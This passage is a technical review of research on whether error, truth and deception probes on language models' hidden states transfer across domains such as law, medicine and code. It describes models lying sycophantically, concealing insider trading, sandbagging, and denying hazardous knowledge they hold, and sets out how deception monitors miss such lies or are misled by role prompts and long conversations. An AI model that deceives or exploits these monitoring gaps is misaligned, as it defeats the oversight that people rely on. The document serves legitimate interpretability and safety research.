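A classifier trained on the biology data might fail on trivia because it learned a shortcut. The team kept only questions where all ten sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong, and graded the answers by string matching. BioASQ as a whole mixes yes/no questions with requests for names and lists, and string matching marks answers correct at very different rates across these types. If the team's sample kept that mix, a classifier could do well by recognising the type of question, which wouldn't help on trivia.

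### Six domains, including law and code

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, carried out the widest test across professional fields. They used one dataset for each of six domains:

- general knowledge: TriviaQA, with answers in free text
- law: CaseHOLD, where the model picks the correct holding from five options
- finance: FinancialPhraseBank, where it labels the sentiment of a sentence
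- science: ARC-Challenge, a school exam with four options per question
- morals: ETHICS, where it makes a yes-or-no judgement about everyday conduct
- code: Devign, where it says whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability

They asked five models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each dataset. They then fitted a sparse classifier in each domain and tested it in all six. The classifier's feature for each neuron was the neuron's activation multiplied by the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state. The table gives the AUROCs averaged over the five models.

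| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
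| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The mean is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a transfer gap of 0.220. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28 per cent, which is 0.220 divided by 0.783. But the advantage over chance (0.5) falls from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78 per cent.

The code classifiers barely work even on code, so their results provide little evidence about transfer. With code excluded, the mean still falls from 0.823 within domains to 0.590 across domains, a loss of 72 per cent of the advantage over chance. The gap also appears in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

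The top row most closely matches the case of a company that trains a detector on trivia and then sells it to law firms and banks. The scores for that case, 0.582 and 0.617, are not much better than guessing.

Law and science are the exception. A classifier fitted on law scores 0.698 on science, and one fitted on science scores 0.722 on law. In Mistral-7B the figures are 0.873 and 0.845, close to the classifiers' scores on their own domains. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields depend on structured logical reasoning. But the law and science datasets, CaseHOLD and ARC-Challenge, are the only two multiple-choice datasets in the study, so the classifiers may share a signal for picking the wrong option, regardless of subject.

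Some classifiers scored well below chance. In Nemotron-4B, the code classifier scored 0.210 on morals. In Phi-3.5-mini, the law and science classifiers scored 0.256 and 0.332 on morals. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another.

A model that gives one answer too often could produce the same pattern without any representation of error. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 70 of 100 code questions and "no" to the other 30, and 35 of the "yes" answers and 5 of the "no" answers are wrong. A classifier that detects only the answer "yes" then has an AUROC of 0.65 for errors. If the model overuses "no" to the same extent on moral questions, the same classifier scores 0.35 there.

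Individual cells in the transfer matrix also vary in reliability. After removing unusable responses, Vaddi and Vaddi had between 26 and 264 test examples per model and domain. The smallest set was moral judgements by Llama-3.1-8B, where the 95 per cent interval for the classifier's score on the domain it was trained on runs from 0.54 to 0.94. For the same model on finance, the score is 0.890 in the matrix but 0.662 in their separate reliability analysis. Such discrepancies hardly affect the overall result, since the mean in-domain score is 0.793 in the reliability analysis and 0.783 in the matrix, but they are a good reason not to base a theory on any one cell.

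### Scaling the neurons

If different neurons caused errors in different domains, changing the neurons for one domain should change only that domain's error rate. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this in three models with 200 new questions per domain, multiplying the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Setting the activations to zero changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points within the domain and 0.01 points in other domains. Tripling them changed it by less than half a point in either case. None of the changes was statistically significant.

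Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect, but it wouldn't help a hospital because the model became less accurate. Setting nine neurons to zero in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. If these neurons caused errors, accuracy should have risen. Suppressing randomly chosen neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, so most of the drop may come from suppressing any neurons rather than these nine in particular.

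Gao and colleagues instead measured how readily a model goes along with false premises, misleading passages, mistaken users and harmful requests. Amplifying the neurons they identified generally made models more compliant, so these neurons may affect willingness to answer more than the accuracy of answers. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, suppressing neurons had almost no effect anywhere, so it doesn't support their warning that suppressing the wrong domain's neurons could do harm.

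### Domain or dataset

Vaddi and Vaddi use one dataset per domain, and each dataset has its own task and answer format. The model writes an answer for trivia, chooses one of five options for law, and labels sentiment for finance. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that their result reflects the model's internal computation, and not the evaluation setup, because the neurons themselves differ between domains. But a model also uses neurons to process the format, so the difference in format could explain why the neurons differ.

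Their own data show that the prompt can greatly affect how many neurons are selected. When they kept the same trivia questions and changed only the prompt, asking the models to think step by step, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some of this change would occur anyway because sparse selection is unstable, but none of it came from a change of subject.

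To separate the two explanations, studies must change the subject but keep the format. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, trained detectors on questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists, then tested them on questions of the same form about athletes, musicians and buildings. The AUROC of a small neural network that reads hidden states fell from 0.657 to 0.612, a loss of 29 per cent of its already small advantage over guessing. Another detector based on internal representations improved from 0.646 to 0.753.

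*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on plain statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Probes fitted on one subject transferred to the others, and did so better in chat models than in base models. Mishra and colleagues likewise found only a small loss in performance between medical specialties within one exam.

Transfer can also fail when the professional field stays the same. TruthfulQA and HaluEval are both general benchmarks, but in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes fitted on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the signal was present, but in a different direction.

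Training on the same kind of task doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, and tested them on HaluEval. The detectors scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether question format caused the failure. Their probe lost 0.12 AUROC on medical questions from the MMLU exam, which has the same four-option format as the training exam. They also rewrote questions from MedMCQA, the exam with the largest loss, as patient cases in the style of the training exam, without changing the answers. They conclude that format does not explain the failure. Rewriting the original questions as clinical notes, patient questions or casual messages lowered AUROC by about 0.10, three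 times the drop from a new specialty. The remaining possible causes include how each exam's writers invent wrong options.

The mix of errors a model makes also varies between datasets. Tong and colleagues classified a model's errors by whether it lacked the fact, had learned a wrong one, was distracted by the context or reasoned inconsistently. On TriviaQA, 48 per cent of errors came from wrong knowledge and 11 per cent from distraction. On the word problems in GSM8K, 7 per cent came from wrong knowledge and 47 per cent from distraction. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rules for sorting errors differed between datasets, but a probe trained on the TriviaQA errors would have few examples of distraction, the most common error on GSM8K.

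Vaddi and Vaddi marked answers by comparing strings, which can mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) warns that such rough marking rules can create a false probe signal that persists even in transfer tests. It also found that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states when models wrote their own answers.

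Some of the variation comes from the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted correctness probes on three datasets and measured their margin over always guessing the more common label. On new datasets, the probes kept about four fifths of that margin in a Llama model but lost all of it in Gemma and Qwen models. *ICR Probe* (2025), a detector that tracks how hidden states change between layers, lost 8.6 per cent of its AUROC on average when it moved between datasets, far less than Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers did. None of their models had more than 8 billion parameters, and apart from Gao and colleagues' result on biology, these studies mostly did not test larger models.

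A probe fitted on one dataset often fails on another, but changing only the subject usually hurts its performance less than changing the dataset. These results support a narrower claim than "each field has its own error signal". To measure the effect of field properly, researchers would need trivia, medical and legal questions with the same format, the same way of writing wrong options and a similar mix of errors.

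### Legal errors

There is little evidence on law. The only direct measurement of a general detector on a separate legal test is Vaddi and Vaddi's 0.582, from one multiple-choice dataset and five small models. Azizian and colleagues had no legal data. Orgad and colleagues recommend probes made specifically for law and medicine, but they had no legal data either. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) includes prompts about landmark court cases in its training data, but mixes them with biographies, citations and other topics, as Obeso and colleagues did.

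Classifiers do much better with legal training data. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers averaged 0.796 when trained and tested on CaseHOLD, about the same as for science and finance. Unusual legal phrasing might still weaken the signal these classifiers rely on. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that true and false statements become harder to separate as the wording becomes less like ordinary text, for example through typos or reversed word order. They fitted new probes on the altered text, so the signal itself had weakened. The effect was larger in some subjects, such as history, than in others, such as marketing and sociology.

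Most recent work on legal errors studies what the systems write. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines whole answers and individual claims from systems that look up documents before they reply. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) explains that a general fact-checker may struggle because an answer can sound right and cite a real case but misstate what the court decided. A probe for invented names would miss this error because the case is real.

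Even within law, errors differ by type. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the statutes and precedents that models cited in their essays. The models got 66.9 per cent of the precedent citations wrong (295 errors) but only 14.8 per cent of the statute citations (381 errors). From these figures, a probe that detected only whether a citation was to a precedent would have an AUROC of about 0.69 for errors. It would look like a modest legal error detector even though it couldn't distinguish a real precedent from a false one, so anyone testing a legal probe should score the two kinds of citation separately.

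## The case that general and specific directions coexist

Vaddi and Vaddi's trivia classifiers did little better than guessing on legal questions. Trivia errors and legal errors may still have something in common inside the model, because such classifiers can miss a signal that both fields share.

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, with little spread around each group's average. On trivia, correct answers average (1, 2) and wrong ones (−1, −2). On medical questions, correct answers average (1, −1) and wrong ones (−1, 1). A probe that uses the trivia direction, (1, 2), gives a typical correct medical answer a score of 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1 and a typical wrong one +1, so it ranks medical answers backwards. Yet the first number alone separates correct from wrong answers in both fields.

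The trivia data alone would not lead a probe to rely on that first number, because the second separates trivia answers even better. Adding medical examples changes this, because the average of the two fields' directions is (1, 0.5), which gives the first number more weight. This average direction gives typical correct answers a score of 2 on trivia and 0.5 on medicine, and typical wrong answers −2 and −0.5.

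The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues is that real hidden states have this kind of structure, with more gradations. In their account, some directions separate true from false in every domain, some in a few domains, and some in only one. If so, a model could have a working general direction even though probes fitted on one dataset fail on another.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

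Ying and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.3-70B. They averaged the hidden states at layer 33 over the tokens of each response and fitted logistic regression probes on five kinds of claim:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides (or four)
- empirical: humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes (or 24)
- logical: 99 is less than 100 (or less than 90)
- fictional: Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers (or Tony Stark)
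- ethical: a given everyday action is wrong (or not wrong)

The ethical claims came from ETHICS, the dataset that Vaddi and Vaddi used for morals. Gemini 3 Pro generated the other claims, and the team checked them by hand.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answer to a multiple-choice question in science, mathematics or medicine, then asked again with a message from a self-described expert who preferred a different answer. The model switched in 8.5 per cent of cases, and its new answer counted as a lie because it contradicted the earlier one. In the matching honest example, the same expert endorsed the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the context calls for false statements, so being honest no longer means saying what is literally true.

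Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain, and most transferred well between kinds of truth. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical claims. But the truth probes were close to chance on both sets of lies. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with the sycophancy probe scoring only 0.60 on definitional claims. A single probe fitted on all the domains did well on each of them, including the lies.

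The change of subject is unlikely to be the main reason the truth probes failed on the sycophancy questions, which covered anatomy, clinical knowledge and virology as well as physics and algebra. The probes had already worked across large changes of subject. The sycophancy test also changed why the model gave a false answer, and that seems to have mattered more.

However, none of the five kinds of truth is a professional field. As in Marks and Tegmark's tests, the claims are simple and widely known, and the team supplied the false ones instead of collecting the model's own mistakes.

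Joint training could also succeed without any shared signal. If trivia answers sat at ±(1, 0) and medical answers at ±(0, 1), the direction (1, 1) would separate both, even though it is only the sum of two unrelated signals. Azizian and colleagues' sum of seven probes, which worked on all seven of their tasks, may have been a sum of this kind. To tell whether a joint probe has found a shared signal, researchers have to test it on a domain they left out of training. Ying and colleagues' joint probe came close to the best single-domain probe on deception benchmarks outside its training data. But truth probes generally transferred well except to the two sets of lies, so those benchmarks were an easier test.

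Joint training requires labelled medical errors, which the hospital with a trivia probe hoped to do without.

### Better training data without every domain

A probe may not need labels from every domain if its training data separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such properties in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, they asked a model to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the hidden states for "[11]", which follows the instruction, and "(13)", which is correct. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted on plain and negated facts about cities and Spanish words had an AUROC of 0.105 on such pairs, meaning it almost always scored the wrong answer in the requested format above the correct one.

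They then added a third topic, chemical symbols, and a new kind of training example in which the prompt tells the model to answer a factual question incorrectly. These examples include both the true and the false answer, each labelled by whether it is factually true. With these additions, the probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test.

That perfect score is unsurprising, because the new examples were designed to break the link between truth and obedience. The persona test is better evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues prompted models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. Neither probe had seen these characters in training, and the new one scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the earlier one. A probe can therefore miss a general direction when its training data are confounded, even if those data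 contain only simple facts. But the researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly in their ordinary role, so the result applies to false statements about things a model knows, not to gaps in its knowledge.

Restricting what a probe can learn may also help it generalize. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes probes for deception and sycophancy that use only the few directions along which a model's hidden states vary most as it takes on different roles. These probes transferred between datasets better than probes on the full hidden states, perhaps because they had fewer dimensions in which to learn the quirks of one dataset.

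### Separating the directions

Ying and colleagues wanted to isolate general and specific directions within the same hidden states. Their method, Stratified INLP (short for iterative nullspace projection), works as follows:

1. Pool the examples from all domains and fit a probe. Its direction is the first general direction.
2. Project that direction out of every hidden state and fit a new probe on the pooled examples. Repeat several times. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
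3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional claims, to remove directions that only those domains share.
4. Fit probes on each domain separately, using what is left.

In the two-number example, suppose the pooled probe finds the first axis. Projecting it out leaves correct trivia answers at (0, 2) and correct medical answers at (0, −1). A new trivia probe still works on trivia but ranks every medical answer backwards. In the real data, the directions from the last step had high accuracy in their own domains and were mostly near chance elsewhere, so the specific signals were separate rather than opposed as in the example. The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims, its weakest domain, and 1.00 on a deception benchmark about insider trading.

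These results show that some directions work in all the domains tested and others in only one. The model itself may still not use a common truth signal, because the pooled probes are fitted first and can combine several domain-specific signals into one sum.

In a selective erasure experiment, the team used LEACE to remove the linear signal for one kind of truth, such as definitional truth, from the hidden states of every domain. They then fitted new probes on each domain and tested them on all the others. Probes could no longer detect the erased kind of truth, but those for other kinds still worked almost perfectly in their own domains. Transfer between the remaining domains survived for some pairs and collapsed for others.

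The uneven result fits partial overlap, where some groups of domains share directions that others lack. Erasing one domain's direction would have ruined every probe if all domains depended on the same direction, and would have left transfer among the other domains unchanged if they shared nothing.

To estimate the size of these groups, Ying and colleagues modelled a probe's margin over chance as a sum over the subspaces that its training domain A shares with the test domain B:

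AUROC(A→B) − 0.5 ≈ Σ w(A, c), over all groups c that contain both A and B

Here w(A, c) is how much the probe relies on the subspace for group c. Erasing a domain deletes every subspace whose group includes that domain. In the best fit, most of the capacity went to subspaces shared by three to six domains, and little went to a subspace shared by all domains or to subspaces used by only one.

The fitting method partly favours this outcome. It penalises the total size of the subspaces, and a subspace shared by six domains adds no more to the penalty than one used by a single domain, so sharing lowers the penalty. But this doesn't explain why the fit has no subspace common to all domains, since the penalty for that would have been just as low.

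### A similarity measure that tracks transfer

Ying and colleagues also argue that researchers have been comparing probes with the wrong measure. Plain cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, including dimensions in which hidden states hardly vary. Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by the variation in the target domain:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

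Here u is the transferred probe, v is a probe fitted on the target domain, and Σ is the covariance of the target's hidden states. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. For example, if the probes are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two axes are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1, the correlation is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. It is high because nearly all the variation lies along the first axis, where the probes agree. Their plain cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which suggests that they disagree.

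On the truth and lying datasets, this measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for plain cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to eight combinations of model, layer and concept, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks. The measure accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variance in every combination, while plain cosine similarity accounted for as little as 6 per cent.

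They also proved why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between the two groups' average scores on the transferred probe, divided by the spread within the groups. If the groups are equally common, the scores are normally distributed and the target's own probe separates the groups very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and MCS ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. With s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

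The proof also makes the 98 per cent less surprising. When the target's own probe separates the groups almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so correlating another probe's scores with them is close to checking that probe against the labels. The calculation needs labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. Without labelled medical examples, the hospital therefore can't use the measure to predict whether its trivia probe will catch medical errors.

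The slope of the line also changes when one group is much rarer than the other, as dangerous errors usually are. The fit weakens to 79 per cent when the target's probe is a difference of means instead of a logistic regression. Still, the work undercuts the argument that low plain cosines, such as those Azizian and colleagues reported, reveal separate error signals, though it does not affect the evidence from their failed transfers.

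### Sycophancy before and after chat training

A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ying and colleagues compared the two in the Llama and Qwen families. In the base models, the sycophancy and truth probes were more closely aligned and transferred better to each other. Chat training moved sycophantic lying away from the other kinds of falsehood, though in the Qwen models the loss of alignment appeared only when the team regularised the probes more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift helps explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together.

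*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) measured how much each attention head's output differed between mistaken and correct users, and between false and true statements. Across twelve models, a median of 67 per cent of the top heads for one comparison were also top heads for the other. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent but left accuracy on factual statements almost unchanged. The heads seem to help keep the model from agreeing with mistaken users, but it can still judge plain statements without them.

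In Mistral-7B, extra training against sycophancy cut sycophantic agreement from 28 to 2 per cent. It barely changed the score of a probe fitted on mistaken users and tested on false statements, which was 0.844 before the training and 0.836 after it.

Such probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, which is better overall than Ying and colleagues' results would suggest. Pandey attributes the difference to probes that overfit the details of one task. The methods also differ. Pandey applied the probe at the end of the prompt and labeled examples by whether the user's claim was false, whereas Ying and colleagues applied theirs to the model's reply and labeled examples by whether that reply contradicted the model's earlier answer. The two findings are compatible, because a model could represent a user's mistake like any other false statement and still be in a different state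 when it agrees with that mistake.

Models can use many of the same heads for two tasks but represent them along different directions. When users asked models to agree with an opinion, many of the same heads were involved as in the factual case, but the direction was almost perpendicular to the factual one, with a cosine below 0.14. A probe relies on a direction, so it could fail even where the heads are shared.

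### Steering with general and specific directions

If a general direction controlled truthfulness, adding it to the hidden states should make a model more accurate on any subject. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

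before and after steering at layer 15. Most domain-specific directions helped a little, raising the difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the model had initially given the correct answer twice the probability of the wrong one, these changes would move the ratio from 2 to about 2.1 or 1.9.

The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. This may be because it is a sum of specific directions, including the sycophancy direction, which did even more harm when added alone. Ying and colleagues point out that the test also suited many of the specific directions, which came from datasets of simple facts.

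The changes were largest when the model was already confident in the correct answer and close to zero when it ranked the wrong one higher. Steering therefore reinforced answers that were already right and corrected few mistakes. For the hospital, even a direction fitted on medical facts might do little to correct wrong answers.

### The layer, the task and the instructions

How general a truth direction looks also depends on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly on statements of that kind. But between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements almost completely backwards, and it began to handle them well only in the middle layers.

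Bürger and colleagues' two-part account of truth comes from their study of layer 12, where the general part, t_G, and the part that flips with negation, t_P, each accounted for about a third of the truth-related variance. At layer 7, t_P accounted for 38 per cent and t_G for about 10 per cent. By the middle layers t_G was larger, and t_P kept shrinking. The two-part structure may therefore be a stage in the model's processing that has largely passed by later layers. A team that tests only one early layer could conclude that no general direction exists, when testing a later layer could have led it to conclude that one does.

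The number of steps in a task also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed, the location of cities, but made the statements harder to check. One set contained statements that exactly two of two listed cities were in a given country, while another required a count among five cities. A probe fitted on the two-city statements scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones, even though the signal was present, since a probe fitted on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Scores fell similarly on arithmetic as the number of operations grew.

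Longer tasks also produced longer statements, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that a probe fitted on one-step facts may struggle with a legal question that requires counting days to a deadline, for reasons that have little to do with law.

Changing the instructions had mixed effects. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those fitted without the question. Plain cosines can mislead, as Ying and colleagues showed, but transfer between the two kinds of prompt also dropped sharply at some layers. Transfer between tasks sometimes improved when both used the question. For example, probes fitted on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 when both tasks included it.

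### Over a conversation

Most of these tests use a single statement or reply, while a patient may talk to an assistant for many turns. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements in short and longer conversations and tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data. The probes still worked well when the conversation ended with the false statement, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed it.

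The probes read only the last token, and the small talk seems to weaken the trace of the falsehood there. Ending every conversation with a fixed prompt to consider truth and lies restored much of the lost accuracy. A prompt to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving all conversations the same ending. The method is not ready for live use, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens first subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic. Computing those averages takes a batch of examples, and a hospital may need to judge a single conversation.

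Longer conversations can also change what a direction represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B on general yes/no questions. They included prompts in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, so that the direction would track facts rather than the reply the prompt called for. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant makes increasingly strange claims about the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones.

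The model's role in the conversation seems to drive these reversals. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped with each change of speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. The reversals were strongest in the largest of the three Gemma models and nearly absent in the smallest, so larger models may be harder to monitor in this respect. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a small number of conversations, several of them deliberately extreme, so it is unclear how often ordinary use would cause a reversal.

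Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. After the chakra conversation, the model still answered 95 per cent of general factual questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero. If a user drew a medical assistant into promoting an unproven cure, a probe might fail in the same way on that subject, and a spot check with trivia questions would not reveal the failure.

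## Whether honesty and deception probes can see honest mistakes

Most of the probes described so far are meant to separate true answers from false ones. Safety researchers also build deception probes to detect when a model is misleading someone. An honesty direction is a deception direction with its sign reversed. A deception probe that works properly should miss many wrong medical answers.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 5 mg. A model lies if it represents the dose as 5 mg but tells a nurse 50 mg, and it makes an honest mistake if it represents the dose as 50 mg and says so. In the second case the statement matches the model's belief, as it does when the model gives a correct dose. A probe that measures only this match should score the mistake like a correct answer, so its AUROC for separating such mistakes from correct answers should be about 0.5 even if the probe has transferred correctly.

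A probe that detects lies about capital cities but misses the lie about the dose has failed to transfer, because the statement conflicts with the model's belief in both cases.

Slips are harder to classify. A model that usually gives the right dose but once writes 50 mg by mistake has the correct knowledge and no intent to deceive. A deception probe should respond to this slip if it tracks conflict between the output and the model's knowledge, but not if it tracks intent to deceive.

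*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) supports the argument about belief. It compares a version of Mistral 7B that hides its harmful aim with one that believes its harmful answers are right. In layers 16 to 21, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent, less often than the honest base model (33 per cent). The second model's beliefs were about what is right, not about medical facts, but the same reasoning applies to a model that sincerely believes a wrong dose is correct.

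A truth probe may not catch that dose either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. Detectors performed poorly when a wrong answer came from the same recall process as correct ones. A model that had learned the wrong dose would probably produce it through that process.

Researchers need to establish what the model believed before counting a missed error against a deception probe. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows one way to do this in customer service. The model first reads a company's policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. A later denial counts as deception only if the model got that question right. A similar check could establish that a legal assistant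 knew a tenant's deadline before misstating it. Such checks are still uncommon, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks the confidently labelled examples it needs.

### How instruction pairs produce a deception direction

The standard recipe comes from representation engineering, a set of methods that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for reading and changing concepts in hidden states. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted it in 2025 to detect strategic deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the adapted version:

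1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one.
3. Record the hidden states at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came first.

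The reply is the same in both cases, so its truth can't help the probe. As a simplification, suppose the hidden state is the sum of a part from the statement, s, and a part from the instruction, a for honest and b for deceptive. The difference is

(s + a) − (s + b) = a − b

and the statement drops out. Leaving off the last five tokens goes further, because the recorded text may stop at "The blue whale is the", before the model has stated the fact. Nothing in this training teaches a probe to recognise a wrong dose.

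Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0 and 4.5 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie. This is weak evidence that the probes would transfer to medicine, because the facts never distinguish the two groups of training examples, so changing them could make little difference. The tests also varied the kind of deception, not the field of knowledge.

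The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). But when Natarajan's team applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, the resulting probe scored only 0.374 on the part of the MASK benchmark that pressures models to lie about well-known facts. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about software problems as deceptive. The probe may respond to answers that depart from the assigned role, as this truthful one did.

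Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar weakness in their tests with characters who hold false beliefs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.862 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character. Its score fell to 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. The probe still scored 0.819 when both kinds followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so sharing a prompt doesn't explain the drop by itself. After a character prompt, though, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the instructions. The researchers suggest that such probes partly track how likely an answer is and whether it follows the instructions, instead of whether it is true.

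### Lies about hazardous knowledge

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. One dataset tests lies about specialist knowledge, drawing on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The model sees a question and has to say whether it knows the answer.

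*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply in this dataset counts as a lie if the model denies knowing an answer but showed a belief about it in a neutral setting. A reply counts as honest if the model admits knowledge it has, or denies knowledge it hasn't shown. Of the probes Kretschmar and colleagues tried, only one detected these lies, and it was trained on the benchmark itself. A language model that read the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it also failed to detect these lies because a transcript doesn't reveal what the speaker knows.

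The models had the knowledge they denied, so this looks like a failure to transfer to specialist knowledge, though *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of layer was part of the problem. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's instruction-pair probe read layer 20 and scored 0.12, which means it usually ranked lies as less deceptive than honest answers. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936, but it still caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows a probe to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

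The 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, with no access to hidden states, would have an AUROC of

(1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) / 2 = 0.916

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe scored 0.779 on them. Random directions could also score high, with the middle 95 per cent scoring up to 0.733, because the lies and honest denials respond to different questions and almost any direction picks up some difference in topic.

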